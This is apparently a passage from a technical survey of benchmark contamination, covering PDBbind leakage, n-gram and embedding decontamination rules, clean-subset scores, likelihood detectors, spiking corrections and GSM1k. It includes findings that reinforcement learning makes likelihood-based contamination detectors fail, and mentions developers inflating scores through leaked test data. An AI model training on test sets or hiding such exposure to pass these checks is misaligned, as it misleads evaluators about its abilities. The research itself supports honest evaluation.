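A model like that would not help a biologist find out which of a hub's many possible partners are real, even if every protein were familiar. To match the intended use, a test has to include the same kind of question the user has and the same proportion of familiar items.

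Bernett and colleagues also published a dataset with much less overlap. The 2026 *Addendum* to the paper on DataSAIL, a program for splitting datasets, points out that this dataset too has some leakage. On DataSAIL's measure of the similarity between the parts of a split, it scored 0.364, while DataSAIL's own split of the same data scored 0.047.

### Drug binding before and after removal

Drug designers need to know how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, will bind to a protein. Many models learn to predict this from PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 protein-ligand complexes with measured binding strengths, and are tested on the CASF benchmark. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared every test complex with every training complex and found close matches in protein, ligand, ligand position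 and binding strength for 49% of the test complexes.

They then deleted 711 training complexes that resembled a test complex, and another 1,451 that closely resembled other training complexes. They call the result CleanSplit. The table shows errors on the 285 complexes of the 2016 CASF test for models trained on either the full data or CleanSplit. An error of 1 means that a typical prediction of binding strength is off by about tenfold. Pafnucy is a 2018 neural network, and GEMS is Graber and colleagues' own model.

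| Method | Full training data | CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five complexes with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, ligand only | 1.424 | 1.572 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |

On CleanSplit, Pafnucy's typical error rose from about 11-fold to about 30-fold, close to that of a simple lookup. With the full data, GEMS did better than a lookup even without information about the protein, so in that case its predictions can't have been based on how the two molecules fit together. The complete GEMS model lost much less accuracy than Pafnucy on CleanSplit. However, Graber and colleagues redesigned it after much worse first results on CleanSplit, so its smaller loss may partly reflect what they learned from testing earlier versions on the benchmark.

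Graber and colleagues also scored GEMS on the 144 test complexes that never had a close match in the full data. The error on the other 141 follows from these figures, since the squared errors average out over the whole test:

| Test complexes | GEMS, full training data | GEMS, CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| All 285 | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| 144 without a close match | 1.483 | 1.367 |
| 141 with a close match in the full data | about 0.88 | about 1.24 |

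After training on the full data, the error was about 0.60 lower on complexes with a close match than on those without one. After training on CleanSplit, which has no close matches for either group, the first group's error was still lower, but only by about 0.12. Difficulty therefore explains roughly a fifth of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from the matches. The estimate is rough because the two versions of GEMS may differ in design as well as in training data.

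Deleting near-copies can also improve a model. GEMS did better on the 144 unmatched complexes after training on CleanSplit, even with about 12% less training data. Feldman's argument is about rare examples, not clusters of near-identical ones, so this result doesn't contradict it.

The filter may exaggerate the effect of leakage, because it deletes a similar training complex only if its binding strength is also close to that of the test complex. A model that relies on its nearest match loses the matches that would have given the right answer and keeps the ones that give a wrong answer, so it could do worse than with no matches at all. Graber and colleagues deliberately kept similar complexes with different binding strengths, because small changes to a molecule that greatly change its binding are useful to learn from.

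The filter also depends on how it measures similarity, just as Ign F1 depends on how DocRED's program matches names. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) found that the usual cut-offs miss many close matches. For example, one rule treats two proteins as different if their sequences are less than 40% identical, but such proteins can belong to the same family and bind ligands in the same place and the same way.

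Again, whether these matches should count against a score depends on how the score is used. A chemist adjusting a known drug for a well-studied protein will usually have similar complexes to learn from, and the original CASF test is closer to that situation. Graber and colleagues want to score the output of programs that design entirely new proteins and ligands, where close matches will be rare. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a separate split designed to keep similar proteins and ligands from appearing in both the training and test sets. The 2026 paper on the binding model GRIPHIN reports results on the original benchmark and both of the stricter splits.

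## Finding test items in the training data of large language models

DocRED's scoring program and the CleanSplit filter both compare a test set with a list of training examples. For most large language models, only the developer has such a list, because few developers publish their training data. This data is text from a large part of the web, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

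Test facts are hard to find in web text, even with access to the data, because the text isn't labelled with facts. DocRED's program finds (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden) by looking up a string. No list of strings could cover every wording of that fact on the web, where a guidebook might give it as a Stockholm address and a history of the Swedish nobility might call the building the House of Nobility.

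It also isn't clear that a test should exclude such facts, since people want language models to learn facts from the web. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, point out that any model that does better than chance must have learned how from something in its training data. In tests of factual knowledge, they would count a verbatim copy of the question as contamination, but probably not other sentences with a similar meaning. Developers therefore mostly search for copies of test items and ignore shared facts, so a question they mark as clean can still be about a fact the model has read many times.

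### Matching word sequences

The standard method looks for runs of consecutive words or tokens that a test item shares with the training text. A run of eight, for example, is called an 8-gram. The method usually ignores capitalization and punctuation. It builds an index of all the runs in the test items, then looks up each run from the training text in that index.

Developers have to decide how long a matching run must be and how much of an item has to match. Short runs can match by accident, while requiring long ones misses copies with small edits. The table shows some of the rules that developers have used since 2020. Singh and colleagues collected the rules for the first four models. The others come from the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024); the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model; *Tmax* (2026), on training data for agents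 that use a command line; and *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, September 2026), on a small model that the carmaker Xpeng built for robots and cars.

| Model or dataset | What the search compares | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark | One shared run |
| PaLM | 8-grams | More than 70% of the item's 8-grams |
| GPT-4 | Three random 50-character strings from each item | One shared string |
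| Llama 2 | Runs of 10 or more tokens, allowing 4 mismatches | 80% of the item's tokens, or 20% in a looser version |
| Phi-4 | 13-grams and 7-grams | One uncommon 13-gram, or a large enough share of 7-grams |
| Security model | 8-grams | More than 50% of the item's tokens |
| Tmax | 13-token runs | One shared run |
| IronLLM | 5-grams, with rare ones weighted more | A combined score of at least 0.8 |

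Several of these rules include some protection against false alarms. Exam questions often share stock phrases, such as "a i only b ii only c iii only", so Phi-4's developers listed common 13-grams and tried not to remove text that contained them. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed training text, instead leaves out of its index any 13-gram that also occurs in a benchmark's own training split. This removes boilerplate, but the search may then miss a test question that is a near-copy of one in the training split, because most of its 13-grams are no longer in the index. About a third of the test questions in Natural Questions are such near-copies.

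Another option is inverse document frequency weighting, which gives more weight to runs that occur in few documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a tool called Decon that uses this method. When a run from a training document matches the index, Decon groups the surrounding matches and adds up their weights, so a shared run of unusual words counts for more than a shared stock phrase.

Yang and colleagues also weight rare runs, and they score questions and answers separately:

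score = 0.75 × overlap with the question + 0.25 × overlap with the answer

An item counts as contaminated if this score is at least 0.8, or if the answer overlap alone is at least 0.5. A training document that contains the whole question but none of the answer scores 0.75, so the rule doesn't flag it automatically. Yang and colleagues settle borderline cases by hand and with benchmark-specific rules. Their formula makes sense if seeing a question without its answer helps a model very little.

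### A flagged item and a paraphrase that escapes

One of Singh and colleagues' examples comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The task is to work out how many of Henry's 650 wheels will be left after he assembles 57 toy cars with four wheels each and 73 toy motorcycles with two each. The closest text in the training data of Llama, a 2023 language model from Meta, was "cars and 73 motorcycles", with the number 84 in place of 57.

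In the rule that Singh and colleagues recommend, an item's contamination score is the length of its longest matching run divided by the length of the item. Henry's problem scores 0.115, which is about 8 tokens out of 70. (Numbers and long words take up several tokens, so four words can be enough for an 8-token match.)

Whether 0.115 counts as contaminated depends on the threshold, which Singh and colleagues set separately for each model and benchmark. On GSM8K, the threshold was 0.10 for the 33-billion-parameter Llama, 0.11 for the 65-billion-parameter one, and 0.12 for the two smaller versions. The same question, with the same match in the training data, therefore counts as contaminated for the two larger models and clean for the two smaller ones.

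The larger models answered the question correctly and the smaller ones didn't. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the match is genuine, but it is weak evidence, because larger models are better at arithmetic anyway, and a text about 84 cars doesn't contain the answer to a question about 57.

Suppose a web page contained this problem and its answer, 276: "A workshop has 650 wheels and builds 73 motorcycles and 57 cars. What is the number of spare wheels?" A model trained on that page could have learned the answer to Henry's question. But every rule in the table would miss the copy, because the two problems never share more than two words in a row.

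### Searching by meaning

Some developers look for paraphrases of test items by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They treat each list as a vector and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. For each test item, they retrieve the training texts with the highest cosines.

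A similar text isn't necessarily a copy. A problem about 12 tricycles and 9 scooters would probably be close to Henry's problem, but developers want models to learn arithmetic from such problems. Yang and colleagues therefore have a language model judge every pair with a cosine above 0.8, and people then check its decisions. An item counts as contaminated only if the training text has the same meaning and tests the same thing.

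Embedding a whole pre-training collection takes much more computation than looking up word sequences in it. Yang and colleagues used embedding search only on the post-training data, which teaches the model to follow instructions, and used 5-grams for the 6.2 trillion tokens of pre-training text. The report on the security model also applies its embedding search only to post-training data. Singh and colleagues tried embedding search on part of a pre-training collection and found that it missed too many similar items.

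In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) argue that searching training data for test items becomes less adequate as training collections grow to trillions of tokens. They propose publishing benchmarks in an encoded form that a model can answer but can't learn from. This would protect future tests, but it doesn't help with scores on benchmarks that are already public.

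### Clean-subset scores

Once developers have marked the contaminated items, they can score the model on the rest. This clean-subset score is the counterpart of Ign F1, but like the unseen-only F1 it leaves out the flagged items completely. Singh and colleagues call the full score minus the clean-subset score the estimated performance gain. Since the full score is a weighted average of the scores on flagged and clean items,

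full score − clean score = share of items flagged × (score on flagged items − score on clean items)

In 2020, OpenAI compared GPT-3's scores on full benchmarks with its scores on only the clean items. It flagged any item that shared a single run of words with the training data, which removed over 90% of the items on some benchmarks. Singh and colleagues calculated that the full score was 3 to 7 points above the clean score on two benchmarks, DROP and PIQA. On a large group of others, it ranged from 9.8 points below to 0.9 above. These differences are hard to interpret because so few clean items remain. If a rule flags 93% of 1,000 questions, the clean score is based on 70 questions and has a standard error of about six points.

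The results also depend on the threshold. For the largest Llama 2 model, the 80% threshold flagged 8–11% of the items in three benchmarks, and the estimated gain was about one point. The 20% threshold flagged 15–26% of the items in two of those benchmarks, and the estimated gain was between 0.9 and 3.1 points.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar comparison, using 8-grams and the threshold that gave the largest gain. Contamination had a large effect on some benchmarks but not others. On SQuAD and MATH, low thresholds flagged many items, but the model did no better on the full set than on the clean items.

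Yang and colleagues published these scores for IronLLM, in percent:

| Benchmark | Full score | Clean-subset score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 76.9 | +1.7 |
| BBH | 37.6 | 37.0 | +0.6 |
| C-Eval | 47.3 | 47.0 | +0.3 |
| IFEval | 75.6 | 75.7 | −0.1 |
| CMMLU | 49.4 | 49.7 | −0.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 60.4 | 61.0 | −0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.1 | 43.1 | −1.0 |
| MBPP | 45.0 | 47.3 | −2.3 |

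They conclude that contamination had a limited effect on their results. They didn't publish the number of flagged items, but the scores imply a minimum. IronLLM can't have answered more than 100% of the flagged GSM8K questions correctly, so the search must have flagged at least about 7% of the benchmark's questions. If it flagged 10%, IronLLM got about 94% of the flagged questions right and 77% of the others, a large difference even though it moves the overall score by only 1.7 points. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about 5%, and the model did much worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest.

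Other developers delete the matching training documents before training. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran Decon on about 62 million documents and removed 243, or about four in a million. They call this rate negligible, but the number of affected test items is more informative, because one web page can contain many questions. The 243 documents matched 517 test items. Of these, 322 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and they make up about 2% of its roughly 14,000 questions. They did not train a model on the unfiltered documents, so the effect of the 243 documents on a model's test scores is unknown.

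In a later step of the same pipeline, Gowtham and colleagues trained a filter to recognise documents that resemble questions in the benchmarks' training splits, and kept any document that passed either this filter or a more general one. A web page that paraphrased a test question would probably resemble the training questions too. Decon would miss it, and the filter would make it more likely to stay in the training data.

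### What a small difference can mean

A small difference between the full and clean scores can have at least three causes: little contamination, a rule that misses most of it, or flagged items that are harder than the rest. The table shows how each could happen on a test of 1,000 questions when the model gets 60% of the uncontaminated questions right. The last column shows how many points exposure added to the full score.

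| Case | Contaminated | Flagged | Full score | Clean score | Difference | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little contamination | 20 | 20 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Poor marking | 200 | 20 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Harder flagged items | 200 | 200 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

In the first two cases, the model gets 90% of the contaminated questions right, compared with the 60% it would have got without seeing them in training. With poor marking, the rule misses 180 of the 200 contaminated questions, which stay in the clean subset and raise its score. In the third case, the contaminated questions are hard, and the model would otherwise have got only 40% of them right. Exposure raises this to 63%, close to the score on ordinary questions, so the difference almost disappears.

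Some evidence suggests that flagged items can be harder than the rest. Singh and colleagues noticed that arithmetic problems often match the training data on meaningless snippets, such as "a mosaic with chips of". When they raised the threshold and moved these problems back into the clean subset, the estimated gain grew, so the model must have done worse on them than on the other clean problems. Flagged items can also be easier, which would bias the difference the other way. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) lists difficulty, format and popularity among the ways exposed and unexposed items may differ.

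Any of these causes could explain IronLLM's small differences. Its search of the pre-training text would miss most paraphrases, and its lower score on the flagged MBPP tasks suggests that they were harder than the others, though chance may also have contributed.

### Choosing a rule by its effect

Singh and colleagues use the difference between the full and clean scores to choose between marking rules. They reason that a good rule flags the items that a model actually benefited from seeing, so the better rule is the one with the larger estimated gain. To allow for chance, they divide the gain by its standard error:

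z = (full score − clean score) / (σ / √N)

N is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of item scores on the full benchmark. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and 400 questions are clean, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a gain of 6 points gives a z of about 2.4.

One study compared four rules for measuring contamination on 13 benchmarks and seven models with searchable training data: four versions of Llama and three of Pythia, a family of open research models. Three rules, modeled on those used for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2, add up all the matches in an item. The fourth, introduced in the study, counts only the longest match. This rule detected a significant gain from contamination in 54 of the 91 model-benchmark pairs, while the others detected one in 33 to 37. Only the longest-match rule detected a significant gain on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, whose questions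 often contain several stock phrases that come from unrelated web pages.

Searching for longer runs worked less well in almost every case. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of the items shared an 8-token run with Llama's training data, but only 33.8% shared a 10-token run. Including the extra items found with shorter runs also raised the estimated gain. Ignoring runs that occurred only once in the training data also missed items that affected the score. *Tmax* counted only runs of 13 tokens, so its results should be read with caution. It found no overlap between its own tasks and two benchmarks, and at most 0.5% for other datasets.

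With the best rule for each benchmark, the largest Llama model scored higher on the full set than on the clean subset. The gap was 25 points on Big Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), 18 points on HumanEval (a programming test), and at least 10 points each on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. Meta had searched for runs of 10 to 50 tokens and reported no effect of contamination on Big Bench Hard or HumanEval for Llama 2. The two models had different training data, so the rules may not fully explain the difference in results.

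These estimates are probably too high. Picking the largest of many differences favours rules and thresholds that benefited from chance. It also favours rules that happen to flag easy items, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They reduce this risk by testing only rules that could plausibly detect copies, but such a rule can still separate easy questions from hard ones. In Big Bench Hard, which combines many kinds of task, a rule that flagged the easier kinds more often would show a gain even if exposure had no effect.

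The method also can't show that contamination had no effect. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, the Pythia models had many matches but no significant gain. The method counts all of these matches as false positives, although the models may have been too weak to learn from the copies.

### Detection without the training data

Outsiders can usually access a model but not its training data, so researchers have looked for signs in its behaviour that it was trained on test items. The main methods are likelihood tests, order tests and guided completion.

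Likelihood tests use the probability that a model gives to each next token. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so an unusually likely test item may have been in the training data. The Loss detector averages over all the tokens in a text. Min-K% averages over only the least likely ones, because an unseen text usually has a few words to which the model gives a low probability. LiRA compares the probabilities with those from a reference model, to account for texts that are easy for any model to predict.

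Order tests check whether a model was trained on a whole benchmark file. The questions in a file are often in an arbitrary order, so a model that never saw the file should not systematically give that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If a tester shuffles the questions 99 times, such a model has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the original order a higher probability than all 99 shuffles. The tester can therefore set the false-positive rate exactly. But the test can't identify which items are contaminated, and it can miss a model that saw the questions in a different order.

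Guided completion asks the model to fill in a missing part of a test item. One version removes a wrong answer from a multiple-choice question and tells the model which answer is correct. Knowing the subject is little help in guessing how the wrong answer was worded, so reproducing it suggests prior exposure. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this with 513 MMLU questions and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They also had the models fill in a missing word from each question. They flagged a question if the model got the word right or reproduced at least half the words of the missing answer.

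Reddy M and Karmakar's completion test flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions, compared with 13.8% for their web search for matching 8-grams and the correct answer. The web search probably missed many copies, since it covered only the top five results for each question. But the completion figure is probably too high, because a reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Reddy M and Karmakar compare the results with a chance rate close to zero, which assumes random guesses from the whole vocabulary.

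DeepSeek-R1's results are especially hard to explain by memory alone. It never reproduced a hidden answer or a missing word exactly, while the other models got the missing word right 50% to 62% of the time. But it matched at least half the words of the hidden answer 76.6% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a form of distributed memory, but long responses would also contain many of the right words.

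### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Recent evidence suggests that these tests are least reliable on reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Developers usually train such models first to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), then reward them for writing correct solutions of their own (reinforcement learning).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. They put half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks into the fine-tuning data and kept the other half unseen. For each question, they averaged the detector's score over eight answers from the model.

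They measured the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen seen question a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. For a model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LiRA's AUROC fell from 89.1% after fine-tuning to 80.1% after reinforcement learning on other questions, and the Loss detector's fell from 75.5% to 61.3%. The contaminated models kept much of their extra accuracy on the benchmarks, so they hadn't simply forgotten the questions.

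A tester can estimate error rates from AUROC by assuming that the scores for seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the unseen questions, LiRA would catch about 54% of the seen questions before reinforcement learning and 33% after it. The Loss detector would catch 25% before and 11% after.

Wang and colleagues trace the decline to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning methods that limits how much a single update can change the model. Reinforcement learning made the model more confident on seen and unseen questions alike and narrowed the probability gap that the detectors rely on. Without clipping, the Loss detector's AUROC fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Further supervised fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination. Detection kept getting worse with more reinforcement learning, and after 156 steps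 the likelihood tests that don't use a reference model were close to chance.

Detection was even worse when Wang and colleagues took models that could already reason well and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Most detectors then performed close to chance. LiRA's AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was 61.3%, which corresponds to catching about 11% of the seen questions at the same 5% false-positive rate. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so high confidence no longer distinguished the seen questions.

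Some of these averages are noisy because two of the six benchmarks come from AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions a year. With 15 seen and 15 unseen questions, a detector no better than chance will often score between 40% and 60%. The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But the Loss and LiRA detectors lost accuracy on larger benchmarks too, so a negative result from a likelihood test is weak evidence that a reasoning model never trained on the test.

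## Measuring and correcting the effect of exposure

The effect of exposure is a model's score minus the score it would have had on the same questions without training on them. Even a perfect detector would not measure this, because it would only identify which questions were in the training data. Suppose a model gets 90% of the seen questions right and 60% of the unseen ones. If the seen questions were easy and it would have got 85% of them right without training on them, exposure accounts for only 5 points of the 30-point gap.

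A model has either trained on a question or not, so researchers can observe its score with exposure or without it, but not both. They need a substitute for the missing score, and their methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

### Counting leaked questions as wrong

The crudest choice is to assume that the missing score is zero. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies this to four public base models, which were trained on general text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model got a few solved examples and one test question, and was allowed to keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

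Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA's science questions and 80.1% of GSM8K. The study's Anti-Hack score marks every leaked question wrong but keeps it in the total. With this scoring, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lost about 1.5 points each.

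The Anti-Hack score is a lower bound because it assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked question by itself. On GSM8K, it reduced ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only 19.9% of the questions were in the clean subset, meaning they were not marked as leaked, so ERNIE must have solved about 86% of those, which is about 5 points below its full score. The clean subset may still contain leaks, since the search finds only questions that a model writes out word for word. On HumanEval, the clean subset had only six problems, and ERNIE solved all of them.

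### Training with and without the test

Researchers who train their own models can directly measure how a model scores without exposure to the test. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text, to which they added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Comparing models of the same size, trained on the same kind of text, isolates the effect of the copies.

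With 10 or fewer copies of the test in their training text, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen it. Scores jumped to their ceiling at around 100 copies, which make up about 2% of the largest model's training text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the gains disappeared, and accuracy was at most 0.04% however many copies a model had seen.

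Exposure changed the models' token probabilities well before it affected their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the best fit to the test text that a model could reach with unlimited training on clean data. Almost all the contaminated models fit the text better than that, even when their training data included only one copy of it. A likelihood test could therefore flag a model whose score had barely changed.

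Longer training on new text weakened the effect of the copies, as did raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

These models were too small to solve competition problems, and the clean ones scored close to zero. The experiment therefore shows how recall of exact text works, but not how much exposure adds to the score of a model that can already do mathematics. The threshold of about 100 copies may also differ for larger models.

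### LeakScale

Singh's LeakScale experiment uses larger models, adds the exposure by fine-tuning, and compares each question with itself, with and without exposure. The tasks are new, and each has four possible answers. In one, a Python program must keep the records whose value meets a minimum of 3, 5, 7 or 9, and an invented code identifies the correct minimum. Nothing in the task connects the code to the number, so a model that has not seen the pairing can only guess.

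There are 2,048 such tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. The method has four steps:

1. Singh randomly splits the tasks of each type into halves A and B, balanced by structure and by the position of the right answer.
2. One copy of the model trains on the pairings for half A, and another copy on those for half B. Both also train on the same unrelated material.
3. Both copies attempt all the tasks, 16 times each.
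4. For each task, Singh subtracts the accuracy of the copy that did not see its pairing from the accuracy of the copy that did, and averages the differences.

Both copies are tested on the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty can't bias this comparison. The table shows the results for two models, in percent or percentage points. In the last column, the task is the same except that its data fields are renamed.

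| Model | Tasks | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect, task reworded | Effect, fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

All the effects are clearly above zero, but they are small given that each pairing appeared 64 times in the fine-tuning data. Since guessing gives 25%, a gain of 10.7 points means the model recalled about 14% of the pairings, and a gain of 3.2 points about 4%.

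The exposure effect survived rewording in LeakScale but not in the MATH experiment, probably because the models had different things to remember. A model that has memorised a solution as a string of text needs the original wording to recall it. In LeakScale, the model only has to link a code to a number, and the code stays the same in every version of the task. Relational facts are more like these code-number pairs, since the name Riddarhuset can prompt "Sweden" in any article.

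The effect sizes don't transfer to other benchmarks. Singh measured the effect of a short, concentrated period of fine-tuning, not the scattered exposure a model gets from web text. Fine-tuning strength and sampling temperature, which both affect the result, also varied between the four combinations. Each combination had only one pair of trained copies, so the margins of error leave out the variation between training runs.

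### Spiking the training data

Developers can't afford to train a large model twice just to measure contamination. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that they contaminate it slightly on purpose. Spiking means inserting some randomly chosen test items into the training data a known number of times and keeping others out. The developer then knows what memorised and unmemorised items look like in the finished model, and can use this to correct scores on the rest of the test:

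1. For each spiked or withheld item, compute a signal of memorisation from the model's token probabilities. Wei and colleagues get their best results with a refinement of the Min-K% detector.
2. Use these items to fit a curve that converts the signal into p, the probability that an item was in the training data. The curve has only two parameters.
3. For each question in the test, estimate q, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure. Wei and colleagues take this from another language model's confidence in the right answer, after calibrating it on items that their model had not seen.
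4. Let y be 1 if the model answered the question correctly and 0 if it didn't, and compute

corrected score = average of [p × q + (1 − p) × y]

If an item was almost certainly not in the training data, the formula keeps the model's actual result. If it almost certainly was, the formula uses the estimate q instead. Suppose a test has five questions:

| Question | Result (y) | Probably in training (p) | Probably right without exposure (q) | Corrected result |
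|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The correction lowers the score from 80% to 2.96/5, or 59%. Wei and colleagues also tested two simpler corrections that each use only one of the probabilities. Weighting each result by 1 − p, which nearly drops the suspicious questions, gives 2.1/3.0, or 70%. Averaging q and ignoring the model's results gives 54%. Weighting gives a higher score than the full formula because the two suspicious questions were harder than average, so nearly dropping them leaves an easier test. Clean-subset scores have the same problem.

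### How accurate the correction is

Wei and colleagues tested the method on Hubble, a set of research models that come in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text plus test items, each repeated up to 256 times. The clean model's score stands in for what the contaminated model would have scored without seeing the test items. Using a pair with 8 billion parameters each, they ran 1,000 simulated tests. In each one, they drew 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated, and compared the contaminated model's corrected score with the clean model's actual score.

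The table shows the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points. Contaminated items appeared in the training data once under light contamination, 16 times under medium, and 64 or 256 times under heavy. In the last two columns, only easy or only hard questions were contaminated.

| Method | Light | Medium | Heavy | Heavy, easy questions | Heavy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
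| Clean subset with the largest gain | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Weighting by 1 − p | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Average of q | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Full formula | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The full formula reduced a 13.1-point error to 1.8 points when contamination was random, but it did worse when contamination depended on difficulty. When only easy questions had leaked, the uncorrected score was almost right because the model would have answered those questions correctly anyway, and the correction added an 11-point error. The second row adapts the method of Singh and colleagues, who choose the threshold that gives the largest gain. This adaptation quadrupled the error under light contamination.

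Ten spiked examples were enough to calibrate the memorisation curve, while the estimate of q needed several hundred. A curve calibrated on spiked Wikipedia passages also worked on other tests. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, weighting with this curve cut the error under heavy contamination from 24.0 points to 5.8, but on MMLU with medium contamination, the error rose slightly, from 6.4 to 6.9.

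These results are probably better than a developer would get in practice. The planted items were exact copies, and a paraphrase would leave a weaker trace in the token probabilities. The simulation also removed random differences between the two training runs by using the clean model's answers for every uncontaminated question. Hubble models have not gone through reinforcement learning, which made likelihood signals much weaker in the reasoning models described earlier. An outsider can't use the method unless the developer plants items in the training data and publishes a list of them.

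### A second version of the test

Outsiders can write new questions in the style of a benchmark and compare a model's scores on the two sets. The best-known example is GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K that Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers produced its 1,205 problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one with the same number of steps. Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the distribution of answer sizes matched GSM8K's too.

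Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways that the copy was as hard as the original:

- People tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
- Two language models older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

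The timed test is weak evidence, since the results varied so much between people that it could easily have missed a 10% difference in difficulty. The old models are a better control, because they can't have trained on GSM8K, but there were only two of them and they were poor at arithmetic.

The largest drop on GSM1k was 8 points, though Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a drop of up to 13% for the same comparison. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, had little or no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. If GSM1k were harder, these models should have lost points too, although weaker models may be more sensitive to difficulty.

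A gap of this kind doesn't have to come from contamination. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between a model's gap and the probability it assigned to the GSM8K test questions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K examples in their published training data but almost no gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test questions fairly low probabilities. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a model that rewards good reasoning steps, which may have indirectly given Math-Shepherd information about GSM8K solutions. Developers can also widen the gap by training on very similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark. The gap also includes the effect of any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

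### Whether a new test is equally hard

Small differences in the mix of easy and hard questions can produce gaps as large as GSM1k's. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a benchmark score as the model's average performance across difficulty levels, weighted by the number of questions at each level. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. It scores 78% on a test with 30% hard questions and 70% on a test with 50%, an 8-point gap without any exposure.

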